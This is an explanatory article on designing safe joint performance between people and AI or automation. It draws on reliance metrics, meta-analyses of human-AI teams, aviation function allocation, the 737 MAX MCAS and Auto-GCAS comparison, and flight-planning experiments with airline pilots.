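# Design guidelines for safe joint performance by people and AI systems

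## What joint performance is and how a design guideline can be tested

Many jobs now pair a person with software that makes its own judgments. A hospital system flags patients who may be getting worse, and a nurse decides whom to see first. A car steers itself along a motorway while the driver watches the road. Safety depends partly on how good the software is and partly on how the person responds to its output. That response depends on how the designers split the work and what they put on the screen. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have written advice for designers for decades, first for cockpits and control rooms and more recently for AI products.

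*Joint performance* is how well the person and the AI system do the task together. Their scores when working alone do not determine it, because it also depends on who corrects whom. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when there are more than two options, the pair may settle on an answer that neither proposed at first. *Function allocation* is the decision about which parts of a task the person does, which the machine does, and who has the final say on each. Engineers often describe the machine's share as a level of automation, from none to full. A *design guideline* is a general recommendation for how a system should behave or what its interface should show. Evaluators also use short guidelines, called heuristics, as a checklist for inspecting a design.

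Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) illustrate all of this at small scale in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. They asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service and to choose between pairs of SUVs. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, which could look up the figures and do the division. Under this function allocation, the person made the choice. For the last pair, the researchers picked a car that the tool tended to get wrong. It gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, so the roomiest car looked like the smallest.

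A shopper who accepts that figure shows *over-reliance*, which means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring the output when it is right, as when a shopper distrusts a correct figure and buys the worse car. In a second experiment, some participants saw colours marking the figures most likely to be wrong, which applied the design guideline of showing people how sure the system is. They caught more of the wrong figures than the others did and made better choices overall.

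### The arithmetic of joint accuracy

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Let *k* be the person's final accuracy on the cases where the AI is right, and *r* the person's final accuracy on the cases where it is wrong. Then

joint accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × r

Under-reliance lowers *k* and over-reliance lowers *r*. The invented example below uses a thousand cases and an AI that is right in 90% of them.

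| | Cases | Person alone gets right | Person with AI gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 900 | 770 (85.6%) | 873 (97%) |
| AI is wrong | 100 | 80 (80%) | 30 (30%) |
| All cases | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 903 (90.3%) |

Total mistakes drop from 150 to 97, which raises average accuracy by about 5 points. But on the cases the AI gets wrong, mistakes rise from 20 to 70, and accuracy falls by 50 points. Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would see the overall improvement and miss this decline.

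Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the mistakes do. Suppose a mistake does 1 unit of harm when the AI was right and *c* units when the AI was wrong. Over the thousand cases, the mistakes made by the person alone do about 130 + 20*c* units of harm, and those made by the pair do 27 + 70*c*. The two totals are equal when *c* is just over 2. Above that point, adding the AI increases the total harm, and when *c* is 10 it more than doubles it, from about 330 to 727.

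There is often reason to fear that the AI's errors are the most harmful ones. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, notes that systems built on neural networks can struggle with data only slightly different from what they were trained on. It calls for testing in rare, off-normal situations at or beyond the edge of the AI's competence. In a cockpit or an intensive care unit, those are often the situations where a mistake does most harm, and they are a large part of the reason to keep a person in the loop. But if an AI's errors fall on trivial cases, the 5-point gain is simply a gain, so someone has to check where the errors fall.

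A low *r* on its own doesn't prove that the AI misled anybody, because the cases the AI gets wrong may be hard for people too. It is more useful to compare *r* with people's unaided score on the same cases (80% in the example). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure reliance on AI. About half of the 22 studies it found use a cruder measure, which counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person would have got it wrong anyway. The other common approach is to record the person's answer before and after the advice and count the changes.

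How often people follow the AI is an even worse guide to joint performance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and users who follow it two times in three. At that same rate of following, joint accuracy is 100% if users override the AI on exactly the cases it gets wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only on cases it gets right.

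The invented fall from 80% to 30% is steep, but the pattern is fairly common in real data. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gathers seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer (simulated in five of the studies), and then gave a final diagnosis. The paper gives the count for every combination of right and wrong answers, and the percentages below are calculated from those counts.

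| Task | AI alone | Clinicians, all cases, before → after AI | Clinicians, cases the AI got wrong, before → after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | 80% | 76 → 77% | 73 → 66% |
| Heartbeat patterns on ECG | 70% | 59 → 66% | 33 → 29% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 78% | 79 → 88% | 78 → 86% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 83% | 73 → 78% | 57 → 49% |
| Bowel inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 81% | 78 → 80% | 46 → 39% |
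| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 80% | 83 → 84% | 73 → 63% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 73% | 77 → 80% | 52 → 42% |

Overall accuracy rose in all seven studies. In six, accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong fell by 4 to 10 points. The exception used only twelve X-ray images, so it is weak evidence. These losses are far smaller than the one in the invented example, possibly because the clinicians had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, though the data can't confirm this.

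Skill does not reliably protect people either. The Daily Northwestern (2003) reported on a University of Pittsburgh experiment in which 33 undergraduates proofread a business letter with or without Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar check. Students with high verbal test scores averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it. Students with lower scores averaged 12.3 without it and 17 with it. The groups were tiny, so the exact figures are not dependable, but in this experiment joint performance on the whole task was worse than that of people working alone, and the difference was larger for the students with high verbal scores.

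### Do the two together beat the better one alone?

Joint performance can be compared with two baselines, and the comparisons give different results. The first baseline is the person working alone. The second is the person or the AI system working alone, whichever performs better. Researchers call beating this second baseline synergy or complementarity.

By the formula, the pair beats the AI alone only if the person fixes more of the AI's errors than they spoil of its correct answers, that is, if (1 − a) × r exceeds a × (1 − k). In the invented example the person fixes 30 and spoils 27, so the pair narrowly beats the AI, 90.3% to 90%. It also beats the person alone, so it has synergy. But synergy doesn't show that a pair is safe, because this one still lost 50 points on the cases where the AI was wrong.

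Campagner and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose the pair always keeps an answer that the person and the AI agree on. Then the pair outperforms both members exactly when the AI is usually wrong in the cases where the person overrules it, and the person was usually wrong in the cases where they give in to the AI. Pairs achieved this synergy in three of their seven clinical studies. In the other four, the AI outperformed the clinicians, who overruled it wrongly more often than rightly.

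A more accurate AI makes the condition harder to meet. If the invented AI's accuracy rises from 90% to 99% while *k* and *r* stay the same, then in a thousand cases the person fixes 3 errors and changes about 30 correct answers to wrong ones. The pair scores 96.3%, which is 2.7 percentage points below the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2024) is the main attempt to measure how well people and AI perform together on average. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments. It covers 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

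People and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than the person alone (*g* = 0.64). So the AI helped people on average, but using only the person or only the AI, whichever was better, would have helped more on the measures the experimenters chose.

Results varied widely around the average. In decision tasks, where people pick from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, it did better (*g* = 0.19), but that estimate rests on only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval includes zero. The difference between the two task types is statistically significant. Which party was stronger mattered more. When the person was better alone, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When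 the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54).

In one set of experiments in the pool, for example, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People spotted fake reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves, which fits these results.

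More than 95% of the systems in this pool had the same function allocation, in which the AI gives its input and the person makes the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate sub-tasks to the person and the AI in advance, and their average effect was positive but far from statistically significant. This matters for guidelines because the 2024 result is mostly about one way of dividing the work.

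Newer evidence does not show the shortfall fading, though there was some reason to think it might be. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis shows no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI only, with an almost entirely new set of studies that comprised 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes as of October 2026. The person and AI together beat the person alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18).

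The two syntheses agree on the direction of both effects. The agreement is stronger evidence because they share few studies, but weaker because they have the same authors and statistical model. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone also uses only a small part of the data, 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Without the outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 but remains significant. The direction of the results looks reliable, but their size looks much less so.

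The analyses differ on details. In the 2024 analysis, neither an explanation from the AI nor a division of labour made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone, and dividing the sub-tasks was associated with better results against both baselines. The division of labour result is more interesting for designers, but Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, and they ran many without correcting for multiple comparisons. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways.

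Neither synthesis reports *r*. Both pool whole-task scores, which can miss the importance of rare errors. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, warning that when rare errors have extremely serious consequences, keeping a person involved may be worthwhile even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided the person catches those errors.

### Five kinds of evidence for a guideline

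People who propose a guideline usually say that evidence supports it. This can mean any of five things, some of which are much stronger support than others.

1. Experts or the earlier literature agree with the guideline. Agreement of this sort weeds out advice that is vague or eccentric, and it passes on lessons from accidents that nobody could ethically repeat in a laboratory. It can't show that a design built on the advice works any better than one that ignores it. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation had attracted years of research interest by the time Vaccaro and colleagues found, in 2024, that neither had a significant effect on average.

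2. Users rate designs that follow the guideline more highly. Ratings are cheap to collect and they do matter, since people abandon tools they dislike. As a measure of performance they are poor. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that software developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks with AI tools while believing they had been 20% faster, a result recounted in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The car shoppers of Spatharioti and colleagues found the AI search more satisfying, and they over-relied on it when it was wrong. Raees and Papangelis make the same point about trust: somebody can trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them.

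3. Average task performance improves. This is the first kind that shows the guideline does anything to the work itself, and a randomised experiment can show that the guideline caused the improvement. The result holds for the mix of easy and hard cases in the experiment, which may not be the mix on the job. It also depends on the baseline, as the two meta-analyses make plain. And the invented example shows how a healthy average can sit on top of a collapse in *r*.

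4. Performance holds up when the AI is wrong. Here the experimenter needs cases on which the AI is known to fail, like the SUV with the wrong cargo figure, and compares people's accuracy on them with and without the guideline. Joint Activity Testing, a method from Ohio State University, does this systematically with cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. For safety this is the most direct laboratory evidence there is, but *k* has to appear next to *r*. In the experiment in *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI in the role of devil's advocate reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, so a report of the first effect alone would have flattered it. Such tests also can't say how often the AI will fail in service. Participants may meet more failures in an hour than a professional would in months, and perhaps stay more alert for it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis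 reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks they had no stake in.

5. Outcomes improve in real use: fewer missed cancers, fewer crashes. This is what everyone ultimately wants to know, and laboratory results are no substitute for it. The National Academies report describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions and then proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, because of conditions there that the developers discovered only in the field. The trouble with field evidence is that it arrives late and rarely isolates one guideline, since a hospital that installs a new system tends to change the staffing, the training and the screen layout along with it. Where disasters are rare to begin with, a few years without one prove very little.

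## Dividing tasks between pilots and flight-deck automation

Airline pilots were using autopilots in the 1930s, and by 1950 American engineers were planning to automate much of air traffic control. The government board in charge of those plans paid for a study of which jobs to leave to people. In the resulting report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), ten psychologists compared the abilities of people with those of the machines of the day.

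| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
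| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

The Fitts list, as people now call it, suggests a simple method of function allocation, in which each function goes to whichever side does it better. Designers still use versions of this method. Some of the human strengths in the left-hand column are out of date, since software now recognises images and recalls facts from enormous stores of text, but Fitts and colleagues expected something like this and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do.

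In a less often quoted part of the same chapter, Fitts and colleagues considered having machines run the traffic in the new system while a person stood by for emergencies. They thought this would often work badly. A person can't take over sensibly without knowing what the traffic is doing and what it was doing shortly before, so the person standing by has to stay alert the whole time. Watching a machine that hardly ever fails is about the worst way to keep somebody alert. They proposed that machines should monitor people instead. Equipment could, for example, make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They offered this as a hypothesis for testing, and the chairman of the committee that submitted the report noted in his foreword that readers might dispute it.

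A method that assigns functions one at a time also assumes that the rest of the job stays the same. Dekker and Woods (2002) dispute this assumption in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a division into "who does what" misses its main effects.

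Holding a steady altitude, for example, is routine work, so it goes to the autopilot under the list. The pilot then has to enter the target altitude, check which mode the autopilot is in, notice if it disconnects, and if so fly by hand with less recent practice. None of these tasks existed in that form before, and the list doesn't cover who should do them or whether anyone can.

Dekker and Woods would replace the question of how to allocate tasks with the question of how to make people and automation get along. That is a fair description of the problem, but engineers still have to decide what the machine will do before they can build it. This decision also arises outside aviation. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role ...* (2025) reviews the literature on function allocation because designers expect to automate new nuclear reactors heavily, which will change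 what the operators do.

### Why the leftover work is the hard work

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains why the tasks left to operators tend to be the difficult ones. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers automate the parts of a job that they can specify in advance. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

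Taking over from automation requires skills that people lose when the automation does the work. Someone who hasn't controlled a process by hand for months tends to overcorrect, so the process swings back and forth around its target. This makes it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own control. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mostly by running it. Bainbridge mentions a worry that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

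Even a skilled operator needs an up-to-date picture of what is going on. Operators of manual plants might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A pilot who gets control back from an autopilot without warning gets no such time to prepare. The handover also usually happens because something has gone wrong, when the work demands more skill than usual.

Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more factors, nobody can check its reasoning as it goes along, so the person monitoring it can only judge whether the results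 look acceptable. This applies at least as strongly to current AI systems as to the plant computers of 1983.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, describes China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine in 1985 while the crew were relying on the autopilot. The pilot became disoriented and the aircraft fell about 30,000 feet. Two years earlier, Bainbridge had recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously and raise an alarm when they detect unusual changes in what they control.

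*Ironies of Automation* is mostly argument, and the few experiments it cites do not all show automation making things worse. In one, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but in a complex cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot. In another, pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that the autopilot then freed the pilots to think. These results do not justify having pilots fly by hand as much as possible.

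Whether people or automation should respond to a failure depends on how quickly it develops. If the operator can leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what has happened, a manual response is reasonable. If disaster follows within seconds, Bainbridge says the response must be automatic and reliable, and that nobody should build the process if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For failures that develop at speeds in between, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised heavily on a realistic simulator. The automation that fails least often may need the most spending on training, because its operators get little practice on the job.

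### Levels of automation

The Fitts list treats each function as belonging to one side or the other. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described the positions in between, on a scale that later researchers adapted into these ten steps:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
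6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it selects that event for reporting.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

A single number for the level of automation may not show which part of the task the machine does. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore proposed in 2000 that designers set a level separately for four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, an airliner's terrain warning system alerts the pilots to a possible collision with the ground, while the automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) on US F-16 fighters can steer the aircraft away.

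| Stage | Airliner terrain warning | Auto-GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Automatic: position, height, speed | Automatic |
| Analysing it | Automatic: compares the flight path with a terrain map | Automatic |
| Choosing an action | Tells the pilots to pull up (step 4) | Selects the escape manoeuvre itself |
| Carrying it out | The pilots fly it | The system flies it (about step 7) |

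The two are nearly the same for the first half of the task, and all the disagreement about authority concerns the second half.

Some evidence suggests that automation is riskier when it selects actions than when it only analyses information. Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell. But when the automation failed, performance was worse the more automated the system had been, and people were less aware of what was happening. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. The losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. In the earlier arithmetic, more automation raised accuracy when the machine was right (*k*) and lowered it when the machine was wrong (*r*).

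According to the National Academies report, which bases its design advice on this research, AI that helps people understand a situation, for example by combining many sources of data, will probably be the most useful and the least likely to leave them unprepared. AI that completes a whole function, from collecting data to acting, carries the greatest risk. Intermediate levels of automation keep people better informed than full automation, according to the report, but generally not by enough to make up for their being out of the loop.

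Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning disputed how far the lumberjack effect extends. They studied licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale control-room simulator and, in 2019, reported no such trade-off between better routine performance and the drawbacks of automation. This is a serious challenge because much of the earlier evidence came from simplified laboratory tasks, and professionals with years of training may keep track of a plant in ways that volunteers can't. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the effect, which concerns what happens when automation fails.

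That reply seems right, since smooth performance while the automation works is no evidence about *r*. But it doesn't show that the laboratory results hold for professionals. To test that, a study would have to give trained crews a realistic job and then make their automation fail without warning. For now, it is reasonable to treat the effect as a likely hazard that designers should test for, and to rely little on estimates of its size.

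The scale itself is also disputed. Critics quoted by the National Academies say that levels of automation have no scientific grounding and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders answer that the levels give designers a precise way to say what "semi-autonomous" means, and that a system can change level during use. A level does describe who has authority on paper, but this can differ from who decides in practice. A busy pilot who cannot check a suggestion may follow it automatically, so a step 4 system in effect makes the decision. Another crew may keep overriding a system with a much higher nominal level.

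### Applying five requirements to a landing

In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) set out five requirements that any division of work should meet, rather than trying to find the single best one. An aircraft's approach to landing is a good case to apply them to, because the crew must follow a published route with height and speed limits while air traffic controllers keep changing the instructions.

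1. *Each party must be capable of each function it receives.* Many automatic flight systems are not rated to fly an aircraft that is in an unusual attitude, or one that may have ice on vital sensors. Somebody else has to be ready for those situations. The requirement applies to the crew as well, and a design that relies on a pilot watching a faultless display for an hour arguably fails it.

2. *Each party must be capable of its whole set of functions together.* Suppose a controller changes the route at a late stage. The pilots have to answer the controller, find the right charts and reprogram the flight computer, all while descending. They can do any one of these easily. An allocation that lowers the average workload can still make the busiest minutes worse.

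3. *The coordination must be manageable.* Dividing a task creates new work, such as telling the automation what to do and finding out what it is doing. Pressing the button for automatic vertical navigation, for instance, can produce several different behaviours, depending on where the aircraft is relative to its planned path and what height the controller has cleared. The crew have to know which one they have got.

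4. *The allocation must suit the way the work unfolds.* Pitch and speed affect each other. If the pilot controls pitch by hand while the automatic throttle controls speed, a change in thrust can tip the nose up or down, and the pilot must then correct for it. The division looks clean on a diagram and keeps both parties busy in the air.

5. *Designers must choose the allocation deliberately, and early.* Once a company has built the hardware, changing who does what is very expensive, so it tends to patch a poor allocation with procedures and training.

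Feigh and Pritchett also distinguish authority from responsibility. The autopilot may have the authority to fly the descent, but the crew remain responsible for where the aircraft goes. Each such mismatch gives the crew an extra monitoring task, which may not appear in the design documents.

A related Georgia Tech project for NASA made these ideas measurable. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck* simulates an arrival and approach under four task allocations, from highly automated to mostly manual. Each allocation was tested in a normal descent, a late descent, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. The simulation also varied how the pilot divided attention and how many tasks the pilot could handle at once, which gave 144 combinations.

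For these flights, the simulation recorded how much the pilot had to do, how long the pilot was overloaded, how often the automation interrupted and how many air traffic restrictions the aircraft broke. It also counted the monitoring that arose only because the pilot was responsible for something the automation controlled. A designer can compare allocations on such measures before anyone builds a cockpit. However, the pilot was software, so the results depend on how well it imitates a real one. The project's recommendations for future work begin with more validation of the measures. A simulation like this can reveal that an allocation overloads somebody, but tests with real crews are needed to find out whether they would catch an unexpected failure.

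### Must the person always be able to override the machine?

Many designers would add a simpler rule, that the person must always be able to override the machine. Communications of the ACM takes roughly this position on AI assistants, which it says should act like a human co-pilot and leave ultimate control and final responsibility to the user. European aviation guidance on AI also emphasizes how much authority people keep. Fitts and colleagues, by contrast, proposed equipment that would prevent anyone from breaking basic safety rules.

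People usually cite the Boeing 737 MAX in favour of the rule. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how it handled with the nose high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

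On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor gave false readings that caused the flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Formally, the pilots could override MCAS. Thumb switches on the control column reversed its movement of the tail, and a pair of cut-out switches disconnected the tail's electric motor. But MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the thumb switch. Pulling back on the column, which interrupted unwanted nose-down movement of the tail on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual before the first crash.

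The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely, after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them work out that they should use the cut-out switches. The Ethiopian crew also used those switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that adjusts the tail. After the electric power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

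Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted tail movement within about four seconds. In a 2019 review, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement without the sensor failure that could cause it. In the accidents, the failed sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, as well as airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to sort out several apparent problems at once. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic.

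Auto-GCAS takes the controls without the pilot's approval, so it seems at first to contradict the rule. It continually predicts the fighter's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. If only an immediate escape will prevent a collision, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard, and then returns control to the pilot.

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system exists because fighter pilots sometimes can't respond. They may fixate on a target, lose track of which way is up, or pass out in a tight turn, as a student pilot did on a training flight in 2016 before the system recovered his aircraft. Even a conscious pilot may be too slow. Fitts and colleagues cite experiments in which pilots wore blindfolds until they were disoriented and then had to level the aircraft. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls when they looked at the instruments,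 and 1.35 seconds when they looked at the ground. An aircraft descending at 500 feet per second loses nearly 800 feet in 1.55 seconds, before it has started to recover. Bainbridge considered an automatic response necessary for this kind of failure.

But the pilot can also override Auto-GCAS. Both systems satisfy the rule as people usually state it, so the rule can't explain why Auto-GCAS has saved lives when the other system killed people.

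The designs of Auto-GCAS and MCAS explain more of the difference in their outcomes. When Auto-GCAS acts unnecessarily, it normally takes the aircraft away from the ground, whereas MCAS pushed it towards the ground shortly after take-off. Auto-GCAS makes one brief manoeuvre at the last moment, when a pilot who was able to act would already be pulling up. MCAS acted early, on one faulty reading, and again each time the pilots corrected it.

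The authority also differed in practice. F-16 pilots know the system is there, what it will do and how to stop it, while the Lion Air pilots had to diagnose a system nobody had told them about.

The developers of Auto-GCAS ranked doing no harm first among their requirements, staying out of the pilot's way second and avoiding collisions third. Test pilots flew it towards terrain to see whether it would save them, and flew aggressive low-level manoeuvres to see whether it would interfere when they didn't need it. Boeing had relied on an assumption about how quickly pilots would react, and its tests left out most of the confusion that would slow them down.

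Boeing's redesign, which the US aviation regulator approved in November 2020, addressed several of these differences. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot move the tail further than the pilots can counter with the column.

A better version of the rule would require that pilots know about the override and can use it in the time and conditions they will face. It would also distinguish between letting pilots override the automation and requiring them to approve its actions. If Auto-GCAS had to wait for consent, as at step 5 of the scale, it would be useless to an unconscious pilot.

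The National Academies report credits Auto-GCAS with saving multiple lives but warns that the system may make pilots complacent. If some pilots fly lower or watch the ground less because they trust it to step in, a few of its rescues may be from dangers they would otherwise have avoided. Counting rescues therefore can't show whether pilots have become complacent, which would require comparing how they fly with and without the system.

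## Recommending, displaying or critiquing: experiments with pilots and blood-bank staff

Auto-GCAS takes over when there is no time left for advice. People using most decision-support software have minutes or hours to decide, so its designers can choose when advice appears and what form it takes. The software can recommend an answer at the start, display information and leave the answer to the person, or wait for the person's answer and criticise it. Researchers tested these options on working professionals in the 1990s and in 2001, using programs far simpler than current AI systems.

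### Planning a route around a storm

Airliners often change course in flight because of weather. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a planning tool for this job. The pilots had flown 9,300 hours commercially on average. The tool had a map with the aircraft, possible routes, the current weather and a one-hour forecast. It came in three versions, and ten pilots used each:

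- *Sketching.* The pilot clicked out a route from one navigation point to the next, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- *On request.* The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- *Automatic.* The computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one, before the pilot had done anything.

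Pilots with the second and third versions could still sketch their own routes. All 30 pilots worked through the same four storms while thinking aloud.

In the third storm scenario, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the automatic version's recommendation could mislead pilots. It proposed passing to the east, between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge, although a western route was better. The computer treated the forecast as certain, so it did not account for the risk that the gap would close.

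| Pilots out of ten who... | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm 1: took the computer's route (a reasonable one) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Storm 2: took the faster northern route | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Storm 3: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Storm 4: took the northern route, which the computer favoured | 5 | 5 | 7 |

A NASA report on the same experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, claims that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but the counts were only four pilots and one. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.3, so chance could easily have produced the difference. The differences on the first two storms were statistically significant, and the recordings of what pilots looked at and said are more informative than the count on the third storm.

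The pilots did not simply trust the computer. On the third storm, nine of the ten pilots with automatic proposals worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those who could ask for a route. Several pilots with automatic proposals drew a western route but rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then accepted the computer's proposal without considering what would happen if the forecast around it was wrong. One told the researchers afterwards that he preferred the western route.

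With the first storm, the tool changed what pilots paid attention to. Sketchers had to pick each leg of the route. At one navigation point this made them zoom in, and they saw that the direct leg passed close to the forecast storm. Some wondered aloud whether the storm might move further north than predicted, and six of the ten gave it a wider berth. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at the finished route on the national map and decided it was fine. Layton and colleagues explain that pilots who skipped the close-up view didn't consider the question it prompted. This explanation tells a designer what to change, whereas "overreliance", which they call a shallow label, does not.

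Some sketchers also chose poor routes without a recommendation. On the second storm, four went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took 8 minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the winds. On the third storm, one sketcher went around the eastern side, using 24% more fuel than the western route. Another chose the poor eastern route without the computer recommending it, by picking one leg at a time and never comparing the two directions.

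In the earlier arithmetic, the recommendation raised *k*, people's accuracy when the machine was right, and probably lowered *r*, their accuracy when it was wrong. The poor recommendation led towards thunderstorms, a more serious harm than the fuel and minutes that pilots without a recommendation mostly lost. But the advice was bad for only one storm, which the researchers chose for that reason, so an airline can't use the experiment to estimate how often a recommendation would make the outcome worse.

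Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to compare them and look at the weather. They also suggested that it could withhold any route too close to a developing storm. They had not tested either idea, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the options offered and miss a better one. Their own predictions had been incomplete, because they expected automatic proposals to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts but did not foresee that this would happen on the first storm. This is a good reason to test a design on users in specific scenarios before trusting a general prediction of how it will affect them.

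Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, added 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights with the crew. They concluded that an early suggestion can affect how people assess the situation as well as how they compare the options. This weakens the common safety argument that a person in the loop will catch a program's failures, because that person is a less independent check after seeing the program's answer.

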